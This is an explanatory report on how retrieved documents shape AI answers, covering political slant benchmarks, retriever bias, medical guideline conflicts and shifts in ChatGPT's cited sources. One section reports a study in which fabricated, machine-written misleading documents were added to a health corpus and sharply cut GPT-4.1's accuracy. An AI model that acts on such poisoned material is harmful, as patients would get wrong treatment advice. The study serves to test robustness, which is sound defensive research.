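In Portugal, retrieval improved one model's answers to questions about public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports that the model averaged 3.53 out of 5 on direct questions without retrieval and 4.14 with it. The government's own assistant averaged 4.02. Another language model scored the answers, and readers can't tell from the averages whether the better answers kept more of the legal conditions.

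*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions more directly, though with general AI models that searched the web rather than with governments' own assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 generated multiple-choice questions from official pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, and the study used the 4,097 that two researchers both approved. Some wrong options changed a threshold, reversed a condition or altered a deadline, so a model with only a rough idea of the rule could easily choose one. The best of ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78% right. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

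Liu and colleagues attribute 72% of the failures to problems with retrieval. On average, the models did worse on local rules (57%) than on federal ones (66%), perhaps because local sources are scarcer in training data. The overall scores don't show how often a reversed condition misled the models. The researchers made sure that a single page could answer each question, so the test would miss a problem like the one with the eight-month trip, where the first answer was sound and the warning was on another page.

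## News sources with different political leanings

News outlets give several accounts of the same event, whereas a government's guidance pages normally give one official account of a rule. Each news account can be accurate while its choice of facts favors one side. Researchers have measured this slant more directly than they have measured framing in legal advice. They find that the sources' leaning carries over into answers, but that balanced sources don't guarantee balanced answers, because the question, the retriever and the model can each add a slant.

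### One question, three articles

Lai and colleagues built a benchmark called PoliFrameQA to trace which facts from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles end up in an answer. They used groups of three articles about the same event, collected by AllSides, which rates the political leaning of American news outlets. ("Centre" describes an outlet's position relative to others and doesn't mean it is neutral.) A model wrote a question for each group, and the researchers kept only the questions that could be answered from each article alone, which left 1,907 questions and 5,721 articles. Because every article contains an answer to its question, differences between the sources come from the facts the outlets chose to report.

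One question was how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump had influenced Bishop's victory in a special election in North Carolina. The NBC News article began with the ballot scandal that had cancelled the previous result. The Fox News article began with Trump's rally and his attack on the Democratic candidate. An answer based on these two articles and a third credited the rally with energising Republican voters and mentioned the election fraud only briefly, near the end.

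To find out where such emphasis comes from, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer each question from each article separately. Another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 individual facts. About 47,000 were shared by sources of more than one leaning, and about 19,200 came from only one leaning but were neutral. The remaining 5,200 or so, which the researchers call informationally biased, also came from only one leaning, and their selection or emphasis could sway a reader's opinion.

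The last label depends on judgment, and the five people who assessed each of 594 facts agreed only moderately. Agreement between a single annotator and the majority of the other four had a kappa of 0.35. The automated system that labelled the full benchmark had a kappa of 0.45 on facts held back for testing, so its labels are about as dependable as one person's.

The number of biased facts also depends on a cut-off. The system called a fact biased if it estimated that at least 30% of a human panel would call it biased. Lowering the cut-off to 25% would have added 1,731 facts, about a third more. Comparisons between models are therefore safer than claims about how biased any one model is.

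The researchers' examples also suggest that people agree more easily about slanted wording than about a slanted selection of plain statements, which is what the benchmark most needs to detect. Every annotator found bias in "President Trump supports anti-immigrant policies" and "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy", which state opinions as facts or use loaded terms. Only one in five found it in the plain statement that Edward Gallagher, a Navy SEAL accused of war crimes, had been demoted.

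### How much slant reached the answers

PoliFrameQA uses three measures:

- Coverage is the share of the shared and neutral facts that an answer includes.
- The bias ratio is the number of biased facts in the answer divided by the total number of facts in it.
- Selective bias is the share of one leaning's biased facts that the answer repeats. The researchers calculate it separately for left, centre and right.

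Suppose three articles supply 30 shared or neutral facts, and the right-leaning article also supplies two biased ones. An answer containing 20 facts includes 15 of the 30, one of the right's biased facts and one biased fact from the left. Its coverage is 15/30, or 0.50, its bias ratio is 2/20, or 0.10, and its selective bias for the right is 1/2, or 0.50.

Each model in the table read all three articles before answering.

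| Model | Coverage | Bias ratio | Selective bias: left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 0.113 | 0.620 | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.476 | 0.076 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.565 | 0.102 | 0.602 | 0.603 | 0.612 |
| TxGemma 9B | 0.542 | 0.108 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.546 | 0.109 | 0.565 | 0.524 | 0.542 |

The researchers leave GPT-4o-mini out of their rankings because it wrote the reference answers. The other models repeated roughly half to three-fifths of the biased facts from each political leaning, close to the rate at which they included neutral facts. They seem to have passed the slant along without filtering it out or favoring it.

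Lai and colleagues also conclude that the models amplified biased facts from the right more than those from the centre, but the evidence is weak. The gap was only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and every model's confidence interval included zero. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 questions with three of the models, only one showed the gap in every run. In several newer models, biased facts from the centre were the most likely to appear.

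Newer and larger models did no better overall. Across eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, released from 2023 to 2025, the bias ratio stayed between 0.079 and 0.120. The largest had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading assistants of late 2026.

### Why the mitigation methods mostly shortened answers

The researchers tried four ways to reduce the bias. Two changed only the prompt. One explained what left, centre and right reporting look like and asked for balance, and the other added a short request for neutrality. The remaining two retrained the model on pairs of answers graded for bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model to score answers and then uses its scores as a reward, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly. The table gives results for 500 questions.

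| Method | Llama 2 coverage | Llama 2 bias ratio | Qwen2 coverage | Qwen2 bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.079 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| Explanation of leanings | 0.437 | 0.070 | 0.448 | 0.071 |
| Request for neutrality | 0.437 | 0.067 | 0.428 | 0.067 |
| RLHF | 0.404 | 0.064 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO | 0.228 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.024 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) cut the bias ratio the most, but the answers also lost half or more of their coverage, probably because leaving facts out is easier than choosing them well. Training that rewards answers with fewer biased facts can succeed by producing answers with fewer facts overall. A request for neutrality doesn't identify which facts are slanted, and a biased fact may look like any other until someone compares it with what the other articles report.

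The prompts reduced coverage less. With Llama 2, coverage fell by only one point, which is within the margin of error, but much of the improvement in the bias ratio is also within the margin of error.

One set of figures doesn't fit this explanation. After DPO, Qwen2 reportedly repeated 64–69% of each leaning's biased facts, up from 60–61%. Answers with fewer facts overall and more of the biased ones should have a higher bias ratio, but the ratio fell by three-quarters, so the figures for separate leanings may be unreliable.

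### Milder wording in browser summaries

Other evidence suggests that models often tone down slanted news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. The summaries came from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. About 31% of the slanted articles received a more neutral summary, and nearly 95% of the neutral articles received a neutral one.

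The rate of moderation varied widely by browser. Edge moderated 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, Chrome 28% and 30%, and Comet 19% and 21%. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41% versus 23% on average), while the two rates for Democrats were almost equal. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect how the original articles expressed their views.

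These findings are compatible with PoliFrameQA's. The browser study rated slant in framing, tone and evaluative language, while PoliFrameQA counted individual facts. A summary can drop an article's angry adjectives and still repeat its one-sided selection of facts. The browsers also summarised one article at a time, so their models had no competing account to draw on.

### Accurate documents from one side

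PoliFrameQA used one article from each political leaning. In the experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues instead made accurate material from one side more common. Their stance score is the average rating of the answers, where +1 means for, 0 means neutral and −1 means against. If 100 of the 210 answers are for, 60 are neutral and 50 are against, the score is (100 − 50) / 210, or about 0.24.

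Refusals and blocked answers don't count towards the average, because scoring them as 0 would make a system that refuses to answer look neutral.

With the original corpus, the score was +0.043. When the added documents averaged 18.9% of the argumentative material on a topic, the score was +0.373 with supporting documents and −0.325 with opposing ones, as reported earlier. At an average share of 6.4%, the scores still moved to +0.115 and −0.129. At the highest share, an average of fewer than two of the five passages the model read came from the added documents.

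A news archive that licensed more outlets from one side would presumably have a similar effect, even if no one intended the imbalance.

The balanced selection of two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral removed most of the tilt caused by the supporting documents, and it also reduced the tilt caused by the opposing ones. With the prompt unchanged, it moved the score for the opposing documents to +0.038. The researchers then tested the selection on four other models, together with the instruction to weigh both sides. With the supporting documents, scores fell from between +0.318 and +0.495 to between +0.045 and +0.063.

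Unlike the methods in PoliFrameQA, balancing the passages didn't narrow the range of arguments in the answers. On the original corpus, it raised a grading model's rating of how well the answers covered the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, but barely changed the rating of how well the sources supported the answers. The difference from PoliFrameQA makes sense, because balanced selection gives the answering model arguments it would not otherwise have seen.

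Variety alone is a poor substitute for the balancing rule. Passages can differ in content and still argue for the same conclusion. The researchers also tested a common method that picks passages with dissimilar content. It let through slightly fewer of the added opposing documents than the balancing rule did, yet the score was −0.148.

The balancing rule depends on a classifier that sometimes mislabels passages. For a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two passages as opposed because they used words such as "disaster", but they were attacking online voting and supported the machines. The model therefore received four supporting passages, one neutral and none opposed. For ten of the 420 combinations of question and corpus, the retriever found no neutral passage, so another partisan one took its place.

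The stance score has limits too. A system that argued strongly for half the propositions and strongly against the other half would score 0, even though every answer was one-sided. Arguing for a proposition also doesn't mean leaning left or right, since that depends on the proposition.

### Slant from the question and the retriever

Even a politically balanced corpus can return unbalanced passages for a particular user's question. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and right on each story. A model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions about the same aspect of the same story, one from each political viewpoint. In one pair about raising the minimum wage to $10.10, the left-leaning question asked whether it was a fair way to lift nearly a million people out of poverty, and the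 right-leaning question asked whether it would unfairly eliminate about 500,000 jobs.

All six retrievers returned more articles that matched the questioner's side. The researchers scored each list of ten as the share of right-leaning articles minus the share of left-leaning ones. The score differed by only 0.023 to 0.045 on average between the two versions of a question. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the difference equals roughly one such replacement every four to nine searches.

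The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each question's words were associated with the left or right, so partisan vocabulary doesn't fully explain it. When tested on real questions from Reddit forums, all six retrievers again favored the questioner's side among relevant articles, but two showed no clear gap after the adjustment for vocabulary.

This small difference may not be bias, because someone who asks about job losses should get articles about job losses, and those may come more often from right-leaning outlets. The study measured lists of articles, not written answers, so it doesn't show how much of the difference would reach a user.

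The embedding model, which turns questions and passages into numbers for matching, can have its own political leaning. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small embedding model to favor liberal or conservative documents to different degrees. They connected each version to six language models, which had to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to each question. Scores could range from −1 (every choice liberal) to +1 (every choice conservative).

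The results fitted a simple equation:

RAG bias = (s × retrieval bias) + the language model's own bias + a remainder

Here *s* is the model's sensitivity to the documents. If *s* is 0, the leaning of the retrieved document has no effect on the answer, and if *s* is 1, a change in that leaning carries over fully to the answer.

Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85, where negative scores are liberal and positive scores are conservative. When the ordinary embedding model retrieved documents for it, the documents scored −0.43 and the system scored −0.50. Bringing the system to 0 took a retriever with a score of 0.40, which corresponds, for example, to 70% conservative documents and 30% liberal ones. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B reached 0 with a retriever score of only 0.04, while Gemma 2 27B, which had no measurable lean of its own, reached it with documents that leaned slightly liberal.

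A straight line through the two results for Llama 3.1 8B implies that the model would have scored about −0.24 with evenly split documents. Its leaning without documents (−0.85) was therefore a poor guide to its leaning with them, and the remainder in the equation must be large.

Kim and colleagues also ran something close to a corpus swap test, keeping Llama 3.1 405B and the embedding model fixed while changing the ratio of liberal to conservative documents in a small corpus. The bias of the answers changed in proportion. This is some of the most direct evidence that the make-up of a corpus can shift a model's political answers, though the model saw one document at a time and could only pick A or B.

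### A balanced corpus and a model that leans

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) built liberal and conservative knowledge bases from matching statements on 200 topics. The combined knowledge bases had a political leaning score of exactly 0, and the retriever's first results leaned only slightly liberal (−0.12). All four models still favored liberal answers.

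| Model | Score without documents | Refused | Score with five passages | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | 0% | −0.25 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | 0% | −0.42 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 | 65.5% | −0.365 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | 89% | −0.135 | 33.5% |

Retrieval greatly reduced the political lean of Llama and Qwen without removing it. Mistral and Gemma scored as more biased with retrieval than without it, but the comparison is misleading because the score counts a refusal as 0. Without documents, Gemma answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and its score implies that it chose the liberal option in 21 of them. Zhao and colleagues warn that a refusal is not evidence of fairness and that the score should be read alongside the number of questions answered.

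The order of the passages also affected the answers. On political questions, Llama and Gemma gave the most weight to the first passages, while Qwen weighted them all more evenly. Two liberal passages followed by two conservative ones may therefore not cancel out, so balancing only the number of passages could still leave some political slant in the answers.

These are small, older models, but newer ones can lean too. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026), 7,434 Americans rated responses on 20 divisive issues. On average, the default responses from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but Grok 4.1's did not. A developer who balances a corpus and still gets liberal-leaning answers can't assume the corpus is at fault.

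### When equal balance is itself a distortion

The target so far has been a score of 0, but that suits only some questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favors one. Its example is coverage that sets Barack Obama's statement that he was born in Hawaii against the unfounded claim that he was born in Kenya. False balance is itself a slant, which *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) classes as favoring the fringe view.

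A fixed quota of passages could produce false balance. If the first 20 results contain too few opposing passages, the rule that Yang and colleagues tested extends the search to the fiftieth. For a question about whether the climate is warming, this would mean passing over many relevant articles to find two that deny warming, and giving those two as much space as the evidence for it. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing questions with no widely accepted answer. A deployed assistant can't choose its questions, so it would need to recognise when a quota is appropriate.

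Models may not be especially prone to false balance without such a rule. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how models respond to users who are sceptical of settled science, and found that false balance was not their main failure. But a model told to rely on its retrieved passages, and given two from each side, has little chance of avoiding false balance.

The case for balance is stronger when people disagree about values. Stray and colleagues define a neutral response by the approval it receives. They rule out any response if another would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. Of the remaining responses, the neutral one is the one whose approval from the two sides is most equal. They limited their test to questions such as whether to favor carbon taxes, and excluded factual ones such as whether climate change is occurring.

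Responses with one short paragraph for each side met this standard most often. Approval differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average, and it was less than 10% lower than people's approval of responses that argued only for their own view. Approval doesn't show that a response is accurate, however, because a response could please both sides by leaving out a fact that embarrasses both.

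Many political questions mix facts and values, as the minimum wage example does. Whether a higher wage is worth some lost jobs is a question of values, so an assistant should present both sides fairly. Estimates of how many jobs would be lost are factual claims, and the assistant should weigh them by their quality, as it would disputed medical evidence. If it took half its estimates from left-leaning outlets and half from right-leaning ones, it would be judging the evidence by the outlet's politics instead of its quality.

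The user's request can also justify an uneven answer. Suppose a student preparing for a debate asks for the best arguments against a carbon tax. Passages in favor of the tax might help the student anticipate replies, but an answer that gave them equal space would not do what the student asked.

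## Medical articles that endorse or dispute a treatment

Many medical questions, unlike most of the political ones above, have an established answer. Researchers can therefore check whether an assistant's advice is wrong, which a stance score can't measure. Tests with health documents and clinical guidelines show that a slanted corpus can make the advice wrong. A study of COVID-19 articles provides weaker evidence because it measured how closely answers resembled their sources rather than what they recommended.

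### Finding a discourse in word patterns

For *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (2026), Salari, Delfino and colleagues collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine combined with the antibiotic azithromycin. The others came from LitCovid, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, and covered the disease, its spread and evidence-based treatments.

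To sort the articles by discourse, the team used lexical multidimensional analysis, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It works in steps:

1. Software reduces words to their dictionary forms and keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
2. It compares the two sets of articles and picks out keywords that are unusually common in one of them.
3. It finds words that often appear within four words of a keyword, and keeps the 500 strongest pairs from each set.
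4. A statistical technique called factor analysis groups the 1,000 pairs into "dimensions" according to which pairs turn up in the same articles.
5. An expert studies the results and names the discourse at each end of a dimension.

Articles at one end of a dimension use word pairs that are mostly missing from articles at the other end, but the two groups need not express opposing views. Articles at one end of the first dimension promote hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs, while those at the other end discuss the pandemic's effects on mental health.

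The analysis found five dimensions. The researchers used the three that best matched the division between the two sets of articles, and took the five highest-scoring articles from each end of each dimension. They gave the language models only these 30 of the 1,117 articles.

Four models answered 36 questions five times each, with and without retrieval. For each question, a filter limited the search to articles from one discourse, and the retriever picked the three closest passages. The researchers joined all the answers for a discourse into one text and calculated its cosine similarity to the source articles, where 1 is the closest possible match. They used embeddings to compare meaning and weighted word counts to compare vocabulary. The table gives averages for the four models.

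| Discourse | Meaning: no retrieval | Meaning: retrieval | Vocabulary: no retrieval | Vocabulary: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes disputed drugs | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Mental health in the pandemic | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Compares treatments and favors questionable drugs | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Uses statistics to support hydroxychloroquine | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
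| Sharing and discussing data | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

The study's design made higher scores likely regardless of what the answers recommended. The researchers prompted the models to use only the supplied passages, then compared the answers with the discourse those passages came from. A model that repeated an article's claims in order to criticise them would probably have scored higher too. The study compared retrieval with no retrieval. It did not include a corpus swap test, which would have given the models the same question with articles from a rival discourse.

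The paper prints two complete answers, both from Gemini 2.0 Flash without retrieval, which show that the score tracks advice poorly. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini's answer was that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin was not an effective treatment and carried heart risks. A second prompt described a discourse, listed its typical vocabulary and told the model to reflect both. Gemini's answer was then that the combination had "shown promise". The instruction caused this reversal, since no articles were retrieved.

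Gemini's similarity scores moved the other way. Across its answers without retrieval, similarity of meaning fell from 0.81 to 0.75 for the discourse promoting disputed drugs, and from 0.78 to 0.76 for the discourse using statistics to support hydroxychloroquine. If the printed answers are typical, Gemini's advice came closer to the articles even though its similarity scores fell.

Salari and colleagues also report that the second prompt strengthened the effect of retrieval. The average gap in meaning scores between answers with and without retrieval widened from about 0.05 to 0.10, mostly because answers without retrieval became less similar to the articles (0.77 to 0.73). Scores for answers with retrieval barely changed (0.83 to 0.84).

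### One helpful or harmful document

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) scored the conclusions of AI answers to 49 questions about whether a treatment works, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?", 22 of them about COVID-19. Human assessors had already labelled documents for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical consensus). The researchers added misleading documents written by a language model. The most damaging were fabrications written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

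Each question had a neutral wording, one that presumed the right answer and one that presumed the wrong answer. A second model judged whether each reply matched the established medical answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's replies matched it on the 27 questions that were not about COVID-19.

| Document supplied | Neutral wording | Presumes right answer | Presumes wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
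| None | 88.9% | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 97.4% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 37.7% | 50.9% | 32.6% |
| Fabricated | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

A single harmful document written by a person cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from nearly nine questions in ten to less than half. GPT-5 did little better, falling from 82% to 43% correct with neutral wording. The rates without documents are based on only 27 answers each, but the drops are too large to be noise.

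Answers to COVID-19 questions held up better. With neutral wording, GPT-4.1 matched the established answer 86% of the time without documents, 95% with a helpful document, 70% with a harmful one and 19% with a fabricated one. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more carefully on pandemic misinformation than on lesser-known remedies. That seems plausible, but the two sets of questions also used documents from different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

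The wording of the question mattered less than the document. GPT-4.1 scored about 22 points lower when the question presumed the wrong answer and it had nothing to read, but only five points lower when it had a helpful document. The wordings also differed in their supposed source, with some quoting "my doctor" and others something the user had merely heard, so a cleaner test would control for the source too.

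### How far good evidence offsets bad

The researchers next supplied a helpful and a misleading document together. On the questions that weren't about COVID-19, with the right answer presumed, a fabricated document alone gave a rate of 1.7%. Adding a helpful document raised it to 39% when the helpful one came first and 45% when it came second. GPT-4.1 would still have done about twice as well with no documents. Supplying equal numbers of documents from each side worked well for political questions, but it would be a poor remedy here.

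Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that the order of the documents made little difference. But in the three comparisons they spell out, the rate was about six to eight points higher when the helpful document came second.

When given ten passages, GPT-4.1 usually gave the answer that most of them supported. With eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, it gave the established answer to nearly every question. With eight fabricated passages and two helpful ones, it did so for 4% of the general questions and 25% of the COVID-19 questions, even when the wording presumed the right answer. The larger group always came first, so the test can't separate the effect of being in the majority from the effect of coming first. The published percentages also fit totals of only 23 general and 16 COVID-19 questions, so one answer changes a result by several percentage points.

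In the last test, a ranking program chose ten passages from the whole collection. With neutral wording, GPT-4.1 matched the established answer on 13% of the general questions and 25% of the COVID-19 ones, because more than nine in ten of the chosen passages were machine-written and misleading. Such documents made up over three-quarters of the collection, since the researchers had added six for every helpful one. The result shows the risk of using a corpus that someone has flooded with false material, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary medical library.

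### Guidelines that disagree across borders

Respectable medical sources also conflict. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favor a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones emphasize early MRI. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 imaginary cases in which an American imaging guideline conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole.

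When the prompt named no guideline, OpenAI's o3, China's DeepSeek R1 and France's Mistral Large each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference. The researchers then told the models which guideline to use, and in further tests let them search the web or gave them the guideline's full text. The table shows how often the models correctly followed the non-American guidelines.

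| Model | Guideline named | Named, with web search | Named, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 50% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 30% | 63% | 80% |

Here the documents changed the advice on which scan to order, when to order it, or whether to order one at all. The researchers ran the search and full-text tests on the companies' public websites and the other tests through programming interfaces. Hidden instructions may differ between the two, which could explain part of the improvement. Every prompt also named the guideline, so a hospital that only added its national guideline to a large library might see a smaller effect.

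*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with newer models. The Google team compared the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and built 731 patient cases around points on which the editions differ, such as a diagnostic threshold or the first drug to try. They gave the cases to seven Gemini models.

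Without a guideline, the models followed the appropriate recommendation in about 69% of the American versions of the cases and 58% of the international ones. Giving them the matching edition of the guideline raised these rates to 82% and 77%. The wrong edition lowered every model's rate below its level without a guideline, even though the prompt named the region. An out-of-date edition had the same effect in a set of 630 cases about recently revised guidance.

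This is a small-scale corpus swap, with one document instead of a library and no retriever. Each case depended on a specific difference between the editions, so a lower score probably means the model recommended something else, although a vaguer answer would also have lost marks. Gemini models wrote the cases and graded the answers, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

The form of the guidance also mattered. On a separate set of 3,200 cases, every model did better with condensed excerpts than with full articles from the reference work, much as lawyers' short guidelines had worked better than full court rulings for German contracts. Bergamaschi and colleagues think the full articles distract models with advice for other kinds of patient. Finding the right article could also be hard. When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five articles by title, it included the right one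 in 97% of treatment cases but only 56% of cases where the diagnosis was still open, because articles organised by disease are harder to find from symptoms alone.

### Research papers or a clinical guideline

In *Demo*, DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 20 clinicians' questions about Long COVID from different corpora. This is the closest medical parallel to comparing statutes with practice guidance. One corpus held an American consensus guideline and three systematic reviews. Another held 110 of the papers the guideline cites. A third drew on PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research.

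The paper includes three GPT-4o answers to a question about autonomic dysfunction, a fault in the body's automatic control of functions such as heart rate. Using the guideline and reviews, GPT-4o recommended more fluid and salt, compression garments, carefully tailored activity and, if those failed, seeing a specialist. Using the cited papers, it described an imbalance in the nervous system and suggested rehabilitation programmes and an injection to block nerves in the neck. Using PubMed, it recommended exercise training, breathing techniques and several heart drugs.

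These differences could matter a great deal to a patient. Long COVID experts caution against standard exercise programmes because exertion can worsen symptoms, and only the first answer warned about this. The guideline supplied nearly all of that answer's practical steps, while the papers led the model to discuss mechanisms and experimental treatments.

The answers based on the guideline and on the cited papers came from the same model, with the same retriever and number of passages, so the corpus is the most likely cause of the difference. The PubMed answer came from a different search method. The example is also only one question, chosen by the researchers, with one answer per corpus. Over all 20 questions, GPT-4o, the judge, preferred answers based on the guideline and reviews to those based on the other collections in 57.5% to 65% of comparisons, a lead of only a few questions.

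### Handbooks for transplant patients

Patient material from different hospitals can also lead to different instructions. In *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) had one model answer patients' questions separately from each relevant handbook in a set of 102 from 23 American transplant centres. The prompt, printed in their *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), told the model not to use outside medical knowledge.

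In 91% of the 1.77 million comparisons, at least one of the two answers was that the handbook didn't cover the question. Another run of the same model classified 19.8% of the remaining 156,876 pairs as differing in a clinically important way, and only 0.06% as contradicting each other outright. In one example, a centre recommended starting exercise six weeks after a transplant and another recommended starting after eight to twelve weeks.

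Some differences are justified, since a lung patient may need more frequent blood tests than a kidney patient. But among handbooks for heart patients alone, 52 of the 97 comparable pairs of answers about dental care differed substantially. If an assistant searched another hospital's handbook, the patient could get different instructions without any sign that they were local policy.

The 19.8% figure depends heavily on how the model judged the answers. When Li and colleagues asked it to choose a label first and explain the difference afterwards, it kept only four of 40 "divergent" labels and changed 31 to "complementary", meaning the answers were compatible but differed in detail. Retrieval errors may also have created some apparent disagreements, so the handbooks may agree more often than the answers did.

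## Consumer chatbots whose sources change without notice

ChatGPT and other consumer chatbots search the open web, and the mix of sites they cite can change within days without any announcement, whereas a hospital's assistant can search the same handbook until someone replaces it. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue that AI companies are reshaping what the public learns through routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, which to keep up to date and which datasets to buy. Each decision may make sense on its own. They concede that newspapers and libraries also chose what people could read, but say readers could usually see who had made the choice.

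Two examples are the forum site Reddit, which ChatGPT abruptly began citing less, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that stopped updating. A third example, Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, concerns training data rather than what an assistant looks up.

### Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations

The Reddit figures come from Promptwatch, a firm that tracks which brands and websites appear in chatbots' answers. From July 18 to August 7, 2026, Reddit averaged 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*, Reddit's share fell to around 2.5% on August 8 and below 1% on August 14, and averaged 0.52% from August 14 to August 17.

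Promptwatch collects answers through the chatbots' ordinary interfaces and counts only those that name at least one source, as Flize explains. It has no access to OpenAI's records. A site's share is the number of citations to it divided by the number to all sites. Promptwatch's *Top ChatGPT Citations by Domain* leaves out ChatGPT messages that didn't trigger a web search. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison cautions that the firm's data reflect only the prompts it tracks. Those prompts presumably lean towards questions that matter to companies, such as which product to buy.

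A second firm, Brandlight, measured a similar fall between two snapshots taken a week apart, using questions about consumer goods, hospitality and health insurance (*The August Citation Shift*, 2026).

| | Promptwatch | Brandlight |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's share before | 3.83% (July 18 to August 7) | 1.94% (August 9) |
| Reddit's share after | 0.52% (August 14 to 17) | 0.21% (August 16) |
| Relative fall | 86% | 89% |

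In Brandlight's data, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell partly because ChatGPT cited other sites more. Citations to Reddit dropped 81%, from 1,408 to 270, while ChatGPT's citations to all sites rose 64.5%. If Reddit had kept all 1,408 citations, its share would still have fallen to about 1.2%.

Reports of an earlier fall in Reddit citations, in September 2025, differ widely. Klonick and DiResta say Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10% to 2%, but they don't name the firm that measured it. According to Stan Ventures, the search software company Semrush found that the share of sampled answers citing Reddit fell from nearly 60% to about 10%. Both could be right. If an average answer has six citations and never more than one to Reddit, Reddit gets 10% of citations when it appears in 60% of answers and 1.7% when it appears in 10%.

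Other estimates are harder to reconcile. *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations. Here's who actually took them* (2026) reports a fall from 29.2% to 5.3% in 2025. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that the marketing platform Profound found only a small decline, from 1.8% in June to 1.2% in the month to mid-October.

The size of the fall in Reddit's share also depends on the starting date. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Sending 52% Less Referral Traffic (Do You See That?)* reports that the share had risen 87% since July 23, 2025 to a peak of just over 10%, which implies a little over 5% in July. A fall to 2% is a loss of about 60% from the July level, rather than 80% from the peak.

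### Why the share might have fallen

OpenAI has not explained either fall, and its statements after the second leave almost any cause possible. According to the marketing agency Something Inc., OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit.

Many reports blamed a change in how ChatGPT searches. On August 8, the proportion of its searches restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. OpenAI had announced an update to its GPT-5.6 model two days earlier, as Willison notes. A restricted search can help or hurt Reddit. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched one subreddit (a forum within Reddit) and took six of its eight citations from there. But if ChatGPT looks for running shoes only on the Runner's World site, no Reddit thread can appear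 (Mohanadasan, *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*).

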